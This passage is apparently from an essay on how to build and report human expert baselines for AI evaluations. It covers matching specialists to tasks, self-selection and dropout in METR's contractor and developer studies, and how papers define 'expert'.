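The model narrowly beats the best of three people and loses to the best of four. But hiring several people at random is an expensive way to find a specialist. At TasteVal's prices, ten would cost about $91,000 per task, and the best of them would still score slightly lower than one person whose specialty matches the task.

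The random panel is the right comparison for claims about versatility. One researcher who attempted all five tasks would also average 0.52, so the model in the example is more versatile than any single researcher. But a company employs specialists in each field and mostly gives them work in their own, so a claim that the model could replace those employees should be tested against the matched panel.

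### How large the gap is on question-answering benchmarks

The clearest measurement of the gap between specialists and non-specialists comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the question's field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* (From the New World) describes the second group as PhD candidates in other subjects, so the two groups probably differed more in field than in general ability.

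Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. The specialists scored 40 points above that and the outsiders 9. Excluding the specialists' clear mistakes raises their score to 74% and widens the gap. On a scale where guessing is 0 and a specialist is 1, the outsiders would score about 0.2, which suggests the invented 0.4 is too high.

The gap may be smaller in machine learning research for three reasons. GPQA's writers tried to write questions that outsiders could not answer, so part of the gap is by design. Half an hour is also much less time than TasteVal's baseliners had. Finally, pretraining engineers and reinforcement learning researchers both write Python and train neural networks, so they have more in common than physicists and biologists do.

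Evaluators often use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. The checkers score 100% on this subset by construction, so a human baseline for it would need people who had no part in choosing the questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) shows the best model at 95.45%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

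Working outside one's field may also change how a person approaches a task. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) cites a study in which surgeons and internists saw identical medical cases, and the surgeons leaned towards intervening while the internists leaned towards conservative treatment. A reinforcement learning researcher choosing training data might likewise spend the budget on a reinforcement learning method that a data curator would have skipped.

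### Matching within a single discipline

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, matched people to questions more closely. It worked with the Center for AI Safety and 57 virologists to build the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each virologist answered only questions about methods they considered among their strongest. The virologists averaged 22.1%.

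That score seems low for specialists, but the test's format may be much of the reason. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes biology benchmarks on which experts had 15 to 30 minutes to pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. If the virology test worked the same way, a virologist who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get every statement right on only 21% of seven-statement questions (0.8⁷).

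SecureBio tested models and virologists on the same questions, and OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists on subsets matched to their expertise. If SecureBio had assigned the questions at random, the virologists would presumably have scored lower and o3's lead would have been larger. But SecureBio reports no scores for virologists working outside their own methods, so the test does not measure how much the matching affected the virologists' results.

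Later users of the test have been less careful. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) subtracts a human reference of 21.1% from its model's score of 52% to get a lead of 30.9 points. (SecureBio and *AISN 52 an expert virology benchmark* both give the human figure as 22.1%.) The model's score covers the whole test, whereas each virologist answered a personal selection of questions. A virologist who took the whole test would probably score below 22%, so the lead over any one person could be larger than 30.9 points. The lead over a team with a specialist for every method could be about 30.9 points if the virologists' selections were as hard as the rest of the test.

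### When no team has every specialist

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had too few specialists when it measured how well people do on FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics questions. It invited mathematicians to a contest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025, described in *FrontierMath competition*. About forty people took part in eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours for 23 questions and could use the internet, but not AI tools or outside help.

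Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes how the organisers tried to match the questions to the participants. Seven were general questions that a strong undergraduate could attempt. The other 16 were in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which the participating specialists knew. Teams earned an extra point for each field in which they solved a question. But most teams were about half undergraduates, and none had specialists covering all four advanced fields.

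The average team solved 19% of the questions, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. If a question counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it, the human score rises to 35%, above o4-mini's. The team average understates what people can do because every team lacked some specialists, while the combined score overstates it because people had up to eight attempts at each question and o4-mini had one. Epoch AI puts the human baseline for the contest at 20% to 30%, a range that includes o4-mini's score.

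The combined score would be a fairer comparison if the model also got several attempts. Epoch AI later did something similar in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, running a newer model, GPT-5, 32 times and counting the problems it solved at least once.

Epoch AI also estimated a human score for the whole benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of FrontierMath. Weighting the results to match raised the team average from 19% to about 30%, and the combined score from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI doubts this adjustment because the same weighting would give o4-mini about 37%, but it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The easier contest questions may have been unusually easy for their level.

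If the adjustment inflated the human scores by the same proportion as o4-mini's, the corrected figures would be about 15% and 27%, but nobody has checked whether it did. Epoch AI still considers 30% to 50% the most informative range, which is higher than any team's actual score in the contest (13% to 26%). The missing specialists and the mix of questions therefore affect the human baseline more than the differences between the teams do.

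### Three ways to secure a match

The most thorough method is to match people to tasks field by field. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and people to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The tasks were sorted into 33 subfields, and each was assigned to someone with relevant expertise who had not written the questions. The experts scored about 20% on average, and the models scored 14% to 26%.

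The published list of who answered questions on which topics shows that specialties sometimes matched topics only loosely. It includes zoology among the specialties of the people who answered questions on optics and particle physics, and "Digital Technologies Applied To Education" among those for organic chemistry. Some of these people may know more than their listed specialty suggests, but a reader can't tell. The percentages that Sehwag and colleagues give for degrees and fields are consistent with a group of 39 people that included seven physicists, fewer than the nine physics subfields.

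With this method, covering 33 subfields with two independent experts each would take 66 people, unless some could cover several. An evaluator with a smaller budget has to use broader categories, as Mercor does with its five areas, and accept that some people will be matched to tasks only roughly.

Even a good match does not guarantee a good score. The human experts got only 8.8% of the chemistry questions right, compared with 26% in physics, although about a third of them were chemists. Most models also scored lowest in chemistry. The experts could, however, recognise which questions were answerable. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought nobody could predict the result without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however they rated the question. A researcher choosing which experiments to run needs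 that kind of judgement, which an average score does not show.

Some tasks need two specialties in the same person. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on biology tasks that end in code, such as designing DNA fragments for assembly or programming a laboratory robot. Its baseliners had a doctorate in molecular biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience, plus at least a year of hands-on molecular biology and two years of Python. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. Their average scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 out of 1, and every model that did not refuse a task beat the median expert on it.

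On the fragment task, Liu and colleagues report a mean of 0.33 for 12 experts and the percentile that each model's score would reach among them. Together, these figures imply that seven of the experts scored about zero, four scored about 0.75 and one got full marks, since (4 × 0.75 + 1) ÷ 12 = 0.33. The five who could do the task averaged 0.8. Kimi K2.5, one of the models, scored 0.75, more than double the average for all 12 experts but slightly below the average for those five.

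The seven qualified biologists probably knew something about assembling DNA. Liu and colleagues suspect that the coding format held them back, because a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. They found programming errors in several submissions, even after correcting simple slips such as bad indentation before scoring. Requiring two skills leaves fewer people to choose from, and weakness in one can hide strength in the other. Two years of Python on a CV evidently did not ensure that baseliners could program well enough for the task.

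Dropping the seven afterwards would be circular, but a short trial in both skills beforehand could have identified them fairly. TasteVal avoided the problem by having an AI agent write the code. Liu and colleagues propose letting experts use their usual tools, even if the agents use different ones.

The easiest way to match baseliners with tasks in their specialty is to let them choose their own, as PaperBench and Anthropic's study of 28 safety researchers did. People know what they have worked on in more detail than a CV shows. But they may pick tasks that look easy rather than tasks in their field, which can raise the human score.

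When baseliners choose their own tasks, some tasks can also end up without a human baseline, like the three problems that none of the safety researchers chose. If nobody had chosen the GPU task in the worked example's five-specialty benchmark, the evaluator could have reported only four comparisons. The missing tasks may well be those with the fewest available specialists, where a model's breadth would be most useful to an employer. An evaluator can instead assign unpopular tasks to people from neighbouring fields and pay them to read up first, as TasteVal did with all its baseliners.

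### The authors of the research

Epoch AI removed one question from its contest because a participant had written it and was therefore too closely matched to the task to compete fairly. Kirgis and colleagues instead used such people as judges. They gave an AI agent the central question from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing for the conference.

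One paper was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what a tabular model can handle. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. For each paper, the agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, GPU time and $3,000 of model credits.

The authors rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, and their first ideas resembled the authors' early ones. But the agents abandoned those ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data and reported negative findings. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways.

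An author can judge such work in a way few others can. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, had spent months on the question and could see that the agent had tried a few signals without success and wrongly concluded that no useful signal existed. Conference reviewers are often less well matched to what they review. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

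Authors also have reasons to be biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the method they had chosen. Some were also closely involved in the evaluation. David Africa, who helped grade the personas paper, is a co-author of the study, and Stephan Rabanser belongs to both the core evaluation team and the team behind the second paper. The rejections probably don't depend on any bias, though. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections. Both papers also broke the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

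It is harder to say what human standard the authors represent, since they spent much longer than six days on their papers and used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues argue that extra time would not have helped the agents, which left more than half of their model credits unspent. They may be right, but that doesn't show what a person would have achieved in six days. Another researcher in the same field, starting from nothing with the same budget, might also have had their paper rejected.

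The study therefore supports the claim that these agents fell well short of a conference paper on two questions. It does not show that they did worse than a matched specialist would have in the same time. An evaluator could test that by giving such a specialist the same six days and budget, then asking the original author to grade both papers blind.

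## How does self-selection shape who ends up in the baseline?

Evaluators can set entry rules and recruit from the right specialty, but people still decide whether to apply, which task to accept and whether to finish it. This self-selection can change the human score even when the rules are sensible, because the people who remain are rarely a random sample of those who could have taken part.

METR's contractor baselines are a good case to follow from start to finish because METR has published its advertisement, its count of failed attempts and some criticism of its own methods.

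### Who hears of the work and who applies

Only people who learn of the offer can become baseliners. METR's advertisement appeared on a website for effective altruists. For a later trial with open-source developers, METR approached people in its own professional networks and active contributors to popular projects. People tend to know and recommend colleagues they think well of, so recruiting through networks probably raises the human score above what a typical practitioner would get.

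Pay affects who applies. METR offered its contractors $100 an hour plus bonuses, and said it might pay very skilled people more. Mercor's *ML Research Engineer* advertisement offers $75 to $90. Kwa and colleagues value an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a Google engineer at level L4. Mercor's rate is 52% to 63% of that, which might be generous for a doctoral student but would be a pay cut for the Google engineer. Low pay therefore shifts the pool towards students, freelancers and people between jobs. That would lower the baseline score if senior engineers do better at these tasks, although the evidence on experience suggests the effect may be small.

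The required hours also affect who signs up. METR expected contractors to finish at least 16 hours of work by the end of January, which an employed engineer could manage over a few weekends. Mercor's 20 hours a week on top of a 40-hour job would make a 60-hour week, so few people with full-time jobs are likely to accept.

Some engineers and researchers can't apply even if the pay and hours suit them, because their contract forbids paid outside work or their employer doesn't want them helping to test a competitor's models. Nobody counts these people, so it is hard to know how many there are. If such rules are common at frontier labs, they keep out the people who matter most to claims about automating AI research. In a January post on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as lab employees, would be faster than its baseliners.

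Confidentiality and recording could also keep some people out. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that they don't end up in a model's training data, and it records contractors' screens and audio to prevent cheating. Others might take part but score below their real ability. For example, a lab researcher may know an unpublished method that would suit the task but not be free to use it while an outside organisation is recording.

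### Who passes the test and who takes which task

Entry tests such as METR's sample task and Mercor's work trial should raise the human score, since they remove people who can't do the work. They also remove people who don't have a spare day for a trial, some of whom would have done well.

Letting baseliners choose which tasks to attempt, as PaperBench did, tends to raise scores on the tasks they pick and can leave other tasks with no baseline. METR tried to match contractors to suitable tasks, but some tasks still had no human completion time because nobody attempted them or every attempt failed. For those tasks, a METR researcher estimated how long a human would take, sometimes with an expert's help.

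In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could plausibly take two to 32 hours. For single contractors' times, 80% fall within a factor of three. METR checked the estimates against the times of people who succeeded, so if those people are unusually fast, this check has the same weakness as the baselines.

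### Who finishes

About 38% of the contractors' attempts at METR's longer tasks failed. Some people lacked the expertise, some ran out of time, and some gave up for reasons METR could not identify, perhaps because they were interrupted or bored. In the recordings, METR staff saw people abandon tasks that seemed within their ability.

METR's pay scheme encouraged contractors to abandon tasks they were stuck on. Suppose a contractor is stuck on a task that takes people eight hours on average. The advertised bonus for finishing was $50 for each of those hours, or $400. If the contractor sees a one in ten chance of finishing in the next three hours, staying is worth $40 in expected bonus. Switching to a new three-hour task that they are 80% sure of finishing is worth $120. The hourly wage is the same either way, so the contractor can expect to earn more by leaving. METR also told people to give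 up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, because it wanted to collect as many completion times from successful attempts as possible.

Kwa and colleagues averaged only the times of successful attempts because estimating how the chance of success rises with time would have taken many more attempts per task. They also wanted to exclude failures from causes such as boredom, which would not apply to a model.

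The RE-Bench tasks had no required score, and people had eight hours to do as well as they could. But its human baseline counts only those who worked for seven to nine hours, which leaves out anyone who stopped much earlier. If people stopped because they were doing badly, this makes the baseline harder for models to reach.

As an experiment, Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors. They expected about eight hours, the most they paid for per task, but the result was about 1.5 hours. OpenAI's o3 passed that figure in METR's first set of measurements, with a horizon of 94 minutes, but Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because contractors had an incentive to quit. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, proposes measuring models against the success rates people achieved rather than a fixed 50%. This would be a fairer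 comparison if people failed because the tasks were hard, but it would overstate models' abilities if people failed because quitting paid better.

### Ten people and an eight-hour limit

An invented example shows how much the failures can matter. Ten people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Four finish, in 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours, averaging 4.5 hours. The other six are still working when time runs out.

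If each of those six would have needed 12 hours, the ten people would have taken 18 + 72 = 90 hours in total. The true average would then be 9 hours, twice the recorded 4.5. With METR's geometric mean, the recorded length is 4.4 hours and the true length is 8.0, so the gap is slightly smaller.

| If the six who ran out of time had each needed | Average of those who finished | Average of all ten |
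|---|---|---|
| Just over 8 hours | 4.5 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 12 hours | 4.5 hours | 9 hours |
| 30 hours | 4.5 hours | 19.8 hours |

METR's formula depends only on the ratio between a task's length and a model's time horizon, so doubling every length would double every horizon. If this task were typical, a model that succeeds on such tasks half the time would have a recorded horizon of 4.5 hours. Its horizon would be 9 hours if the task's length were the average time for all ten people.

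The lengths of the longer tasks are probably the most understated, because METR's contractors succeeded less than half the time on many of them. This would lower the measured horizons of strong models more than those of weak ones and make progress look slower than it is. Kwa and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

All six people in the example who ran past the limit took more than eight hours, so the evaluator knows, without guessing their times, that the group's average is above 6.6 hours and its median above 8. Survival analysis can also estimate the typical time. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so their survival times are known only to exceed some number. If completion times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as METR has roughly observed, the best fit to these ten records gives a typical time of about nine hours.

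Survival analysis works less well when people leave by choice. If the six had quit after an hour, the evaluator would know only that the average was above 2.4 hours. The method also assumes that people who leave would have taken about as long as those still working at that point, but someone who quits because they are stuck would probably have taken longer.

### The criticism and METR's replies

abstractapplic (2025), in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, objected to the averaging soon after METR published its time horizons. The writer, who had contributed one task, pointed out that people could drop tasks that were going badly and that METR mostly cut them off at eight hours, so averaging only the successful runs would make tasks look too short, especially hard ones.

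The post gives an extreme example of two tasks, one with completion times spread evenly between 1 and 10 hours and the other between 1 and 100. With an eight-hour cut-off, the successful times for both are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours and average 4.5, while the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5. Counting failures would distinguish the tasks, because 78% of people would finish the first in time and only 7% the second.

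abstractapplic trusted the estimated lengths even less. No contractor ever finished the writer's own task, so METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the writer had recruited, and both were paid more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Still, when abstractapplic repeated the analysis without the estimated tasks, the overall trend hardly changed. This may be because models in early 2025 failed nearly all the estimated tasks, so it made little difference whether a task was listed at 10 hours or 18. The post warned that this might not hold for later models.

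Thomas Kwa and Megan Kinniment, who co-wrote the paper, replied in the comments. They mostly discussed a separate part of the post, about tasks that might have leaked into training data, and did not defend the averaging. Kwa said that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselines and that he wished it had them for every task. Kinniment said that METR was more confident in an exponential trend than in the exact horizons.

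METR responded elsewhere to the point about averaging. In its January post, it repeats that people often failed for irrelevant reasons and concedes that survival analysis would increase the measured lengths. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview with Filan, METR researcher Rein agreed that a qualified person's failure is evidence that a task is hard, but thought METR would need more people per task to use that evidence well. That seems right, since there were fewer than five attempts per task on average.

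Filan pointed out that if only successful people count, two tasks can look equally long even though far fewer people can do one of them. For example, multiplying two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes for people who can do it, and solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for people who can do that. Rein replied that METR partly intends this, because it wants to separate how much work a task involves from how much expertise it needs, and other benchmarks already measure expertise.

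Rein's answer makes sense, but it changes what the human baseline represents. If two of ten engineers finish a research task in three hours, it counts as a three-hour task, and the other eight are left out of the reference population. A model with a three-hour horizon would then be matching people who already had the right knowledge, which is a stronger result than matching the typical person METR hired.

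Self-selection probably has a modest effect on METR's main trend. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving every horizon would move their forecast of when models will handle month-long tasks by only about 0.6 years. METR's January post adds that the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors that grow with length would not change the doubling time much. But it also cites a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that systematic errors in the longest tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

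Tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured matter more now that models can do some of them. In METR's original set, 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. In the January 2026 set, 5 of 31 did. METR argued in March that the times for many of the longest tasks are probably overestimates, because the largest values in noisy data tend to be too high. Correcting for the noise might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Ignoring failed attempts shortens the horizons, so it is unclear whether those of current models are too long or too short overall.

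### Developers who won't work without AI

METR's trial of open-source developers shows how selection can change from one year to the next. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), measured how AI tools affect developers' speed. It didn't compare people with a model, but developers had to do half of the tasks without AI, as in many human baselines.

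"Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" reports on 16 developers who were paid $150 an hour to work on their own projects. Each developer listed real issues to work on, and each issue was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Across the 246 issues, developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them faster.

Becker and colleagues warn that developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to take part, because they would have to do half of their work without it. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but after the study one developer said he was unlikely to join a future round for that reason.

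Becker and colleagues also checked for dropout. Three developers failed to complete seven issues assigned to be done without AI, and four failed to complete six issues where AI was allowed. Among the developers who finished everything, AI still slowed work by 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 issues, 11 of them because they were too hard. Becker and colleagues found no sign that the AI rule caused these decisions, but dropping hard issues still makes the remaining ones look quicker than the developers' full list of work.

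METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February, METR (2026) had concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours. Another completed none of the issues he had to do without AI.

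In the new estimates, AI cut working time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, so the study can't show how much of the selection was due to AI.

This matters for anyone now recruiting people for an unaided baseline. Suppose a developer has eight issues that would take three hours each without AI and two that would take 20 hours each, for an average of 6.4 hours. If the developer holds back the two long ones, the average falls to three hours, so unaided people would look more than twice as fast and a model compared with them would look worse than it should.

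The effect of developers refusing to take part is harder to predict. Becker and colleagues note that heavy AI users may become less skilled at working without it, so their absence could raise the unaided score. But if the best engineers adopted AI early, their absence could lower it. Either way, the same advertisement with the same rule against AI would probably attract a different group in 2026 than in early 2025, so the two baselines would not be directly comparable.

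### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is for papers to report how many people received the offer, applied, passed the test, started a task and finished it, along with the reasons people gave for leaving. Without these counts, a paper could use "nine experts" to describe both nine finishers out of ten starters and nine out of forty, which are very different groups. METR reports its failed attempts, so readers can tell that 38% of attempts are missing from the averages. But counts don't show how well the missing people would have done, and they leave out anyone who saw the advertisement and closed the page. Asking people why they declined would help. METR learned from conversations and surveys that developers were avoiding unaided work.

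Assigning tasks at random stops people from choosing the ones they expect to do well on, but evaluators would have to randomize within each specialty to keep tasks matched to people's expertise. Random assignment also can't make anyone finish. METR's developers left some issues undone when they were assigned to work without AI. METR has considered giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them bring their own. That would stop them from holding tasks back, but the work would no longer come from projects they know well. It has also considered assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. This would reduce selective choice of tasks, but METR expects it to make developers even more selective about joining.

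Paying for failed attempts reduces the incentive to quit. METR already paid contractors by the hour whether or not they succeeded, so the problem was the bonus. An evaluator could instead pay a bonus for working the full eight hours or for measurable progress. But some people might then stay at their desks without trying hard. Screen recordings would catch the obvious cases, but someone would have to watch them. This approach also costs more, because people would keep working on hopeless attempts until time ran out. METR suggests that shorter, more intensive studies with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

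Finally, an evaluator can compare the people who finished with those who left on entry test scores, experience and how far they got. If the leavers had much lower test scores, the baseline probably overstates the whole group's ability. This check is weak in small groups. With four finishers, six leavers and a test whose standard deviation is 20 points, the gap between the two groups would have to be about 30 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Similar scores would also be weak evidence that the groups were alike, because the leavers might have differed in something nobody recorded, such as how many free evenings they had.

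## What can a published comparison honestly call an expert?

Evaluators can count how many people applied, took part and dropped out, but they still need a word for those who finished. Most papers use "expert", which means little to readers unless the paper also describes these people.

### How machine learning papers use the word

Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine learning papers to find out what researchers meant by "expert". They searched a computer science bibliography for titles containing phrases such as "domain expert" and "human expert", kept the papers that described building a machine learning system, and recorded how each one defined expertise. Fifty-one papers, or 46%, gave no explicit criteria. For 29 papers, Díaz and Smith couldn't infer a definition even from the design of the study. Researchers who put "expert" in a title might be expected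 to define it more carefully than most, although some of these papers mentioned expertise nowhere else.

When Díaz and Smith could identify a paper's basis for calling someone an expert, it was usually the person's job (31 papers), a degree or certificate (30), or time spent working in the field or with a particular tool (20). Some papers relied on more than one. Díaz and Smith's list of criteria does not include performance on a trial task or recognition by peers, the other two common grounds for the label.

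One of the papers, from 2003, described the three graduate students and one undergraduate who tested its system as "experts in biology". The description may have been fair, since the study needed people who knew textbook biology, but a reader who saw only the phrase would probably picture someone more senior.

Most experts in the reviewed papers labelled data, supplied facts or tried out a finished system, so the review is better evidence of how researchers use the word "expert" than of human baselines. A vague definition is a bigger problem in a baseline, because readers can't interpret the main result without knowing who the baseliners were, whereas not knowing who labelled a dataset may make them doubt some of the labels.

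Díaz and Smith also worry that researchers rarely look for expertise outside formal education and professional certification. They cite a study in which social work graduate students and community members labelled tweets that might predict violence. The community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed, even though community members had helped train the students. Requiring baseliners to have a doctorate could similarly exclude people who would notice things that doctorate holders miss.

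### What a paper should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to report, at a minimum, the number and qualifications of the participants in a human baseline. Developers who call the participants experts must also state each specific field of expertise and either the level of education or the relevant professional experience. For full credit, developers must describe how they recruited participants and disclose anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing every expert from one research group. All of this must appear in the developer's own report, even if another organisation ran the baseline.

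The standard includes a model answer for an imaginary company whose 15 experts all have doctorates: six in microbiology, four in synthetic biology, three in biochemistry and two in virology. They have between 4 and 28 years of experience, averaging 12.3. The company found them through its existing network, referrals and direct approaches to people who had published on the subject, and it warns that 13 of the 15 work in the United States.

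Developers must report how long people had, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the one the model took, for example if people answered only questions in their own field. To get full credit, developers must also describe how they motivated people to do well.

For more detailed guidance, *STREAM (ChemBio)* refers readers to a 2025 position paper on human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues, which includes a checklist. The standard draws on that paper in recommending that evaluators use a power calculation to work out how many participants they need to detect a difference of a given size. It also draws on the paper in recommending that they avoid selection bias in recruitment, offer strong incentives, and acknowledge any changes they made to the test for human participants, such as shortening it. Wei and colleagues also criticise model reports that claim a model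 is "above human average" without saying which humans they mean.

The standard's baseline criteria don't cover how many people started and then left, or how many baseliners worked in the task's own specialty, although a developer would have to disclose if people were tested only on questions that matched their specialty. An evaluator of machine learning research could report both in a few sentences, as in this invented but realistic example: "Twelve people finished the task: seven doctoral students and five engineers, with two to nine years of machine learning experience. Eight worked in the task's own field. We advertised on university mailing lists; 41 people applied, 20 passed a trial task and 16 started."

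General standards can be much less specific. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers the reporting of all kinds of AI evaluations, includes an instruction to pilot an evaluation and calibrate its baselines, but that instruction alone would not require anyone to describe the people involved.

Some machine learning baselines would already meet the minimum in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. PaperBench gives the number of people, their degrees and how it screened them, and Anthropic's study of 28 safety researchers also reports where it found them. The two Anthropic researchers who tuned existing methods in the weak-to-strong study would fail, because neither publication describes their experience. Anthropic's figure of four to eight hours for a skilled researcher to speed up training code would also fail, because Anthropic doesn't report even the number of people behind it.

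The standard covers only what a paper reports, so a weak baseline can meet it. Liu and colleagues described the biologists in ABC-Bench in detail. They also checked résumés, used a freelancing site's screenshot feature to check that nobody used AI, and compared the submissions with answers from AI models. The baseline was still weak on the task where programming seems to have held many of the biologists back, but the paper reported enough for readers to see why.

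### How model reports measured up

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. For most evaluations, two of the researchers judged each criterion independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They then sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

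Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and the remaining seven, including giving an example question, were met by none. These counts combine all the reports, and individual evaluations did worse. For any one evaluation, the Claude Opus 4 report at least partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

Google DeepMind gave no human scores for its chemical and biological tests, so readers could see only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published human expert scores to the company's chart. Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three, which is a much more worrying result for tests of dangerous abilities.

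They disclose that their added baseline also has a mismatch. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct statement, while Gemini only had to pick one answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on an early version of the test that used the easier format, and 44% when SecureBio tested it in the harder one. A gap of that size could make a model that is level with experts seem well ahead of them, even with the same people in the baseline.

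The audit is small and covers companies that were already more open than most. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and they recommend repeating the audit on newer models and in other areas of risk. The standard's developers think it would be fairly easy to extend to evaluations of AI self-improvement, where much of the dispute about expert baselines now lies.

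### Experts who never took the test

An evaluator can also describe an expert in detail without involving a person. *WeirdML Time Horizons* covers 17 unusual machine learning tasks that were too expensive to pay people to attempt. One task is to recognise which of five shapes is hidden among 512 points, some of which are noise, after training on 1,000 examples. Four language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4) instead estimated how long the median AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores.

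The prompt defined this imaginary researcher more precisely than many papers define real ones, as someone who knows the standard machine learning libraries, has never seen the task, works alone without AI help, can experiment freely on one graphics processor and gets five scored submissions. The models also received code that earlier models had written for the task, along with its score.

Even with all that help, the four models' time estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author had also guessed the times for three tasks before seeing the models' estimates. These guesses were about a third of the models' estimates at the easiest score and about an eighth at the hardest.

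The headline figures depend heavily on the time estimates. Using the models' estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 37.7 hours, with a 95% interval from 21.6 to 62.4. If the author's guesses are right, the horizon is three to eight times shorter, or roughly 5 to 13 hours, which is entirely below that interval. The author calculated the interval by resampling the tasks while keeping the models' time estimates fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that all four models' estimates are too high. The trend changes much less, with horizons doubling every 4.8 months on the models' estimates and every 5.7 months on the adjusted ones.

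The author's guesses may be too low, though. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling tasks, a professional with investment banking experience estimated that the tasks would take 12.5 hours on average, but the analysts who did them took more than 18. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the professional imagining an efficient, familiar way of working. The estimate was low by a factor of about 1.5, which is much smaller than the disagreement over WeirdML, so the true WeirdML times could well lie between the two sets of guesses, but only timing people on the tasks would settle it.

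It is also unclear how much a model's time estimate depends on the kind of person named in the prompt. *AgentTime* (2026) asked models how long a task would take "a skilled human professional", then changed the phrase to "a human expert". The estimates shifted by factors of 1.03 and 0.97. Such small shifts may be reasonable, since the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. Comparing a first-year student with a leading specialist would be a better test. Still, a model's "expert" time may not reflect a higher standard than its "professional" time.

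Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, avoid asking for guesses. They infer how long people would take from which models succeed, using item response theory, a method developed for educational testing. It gives the probability that a model solves a task as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

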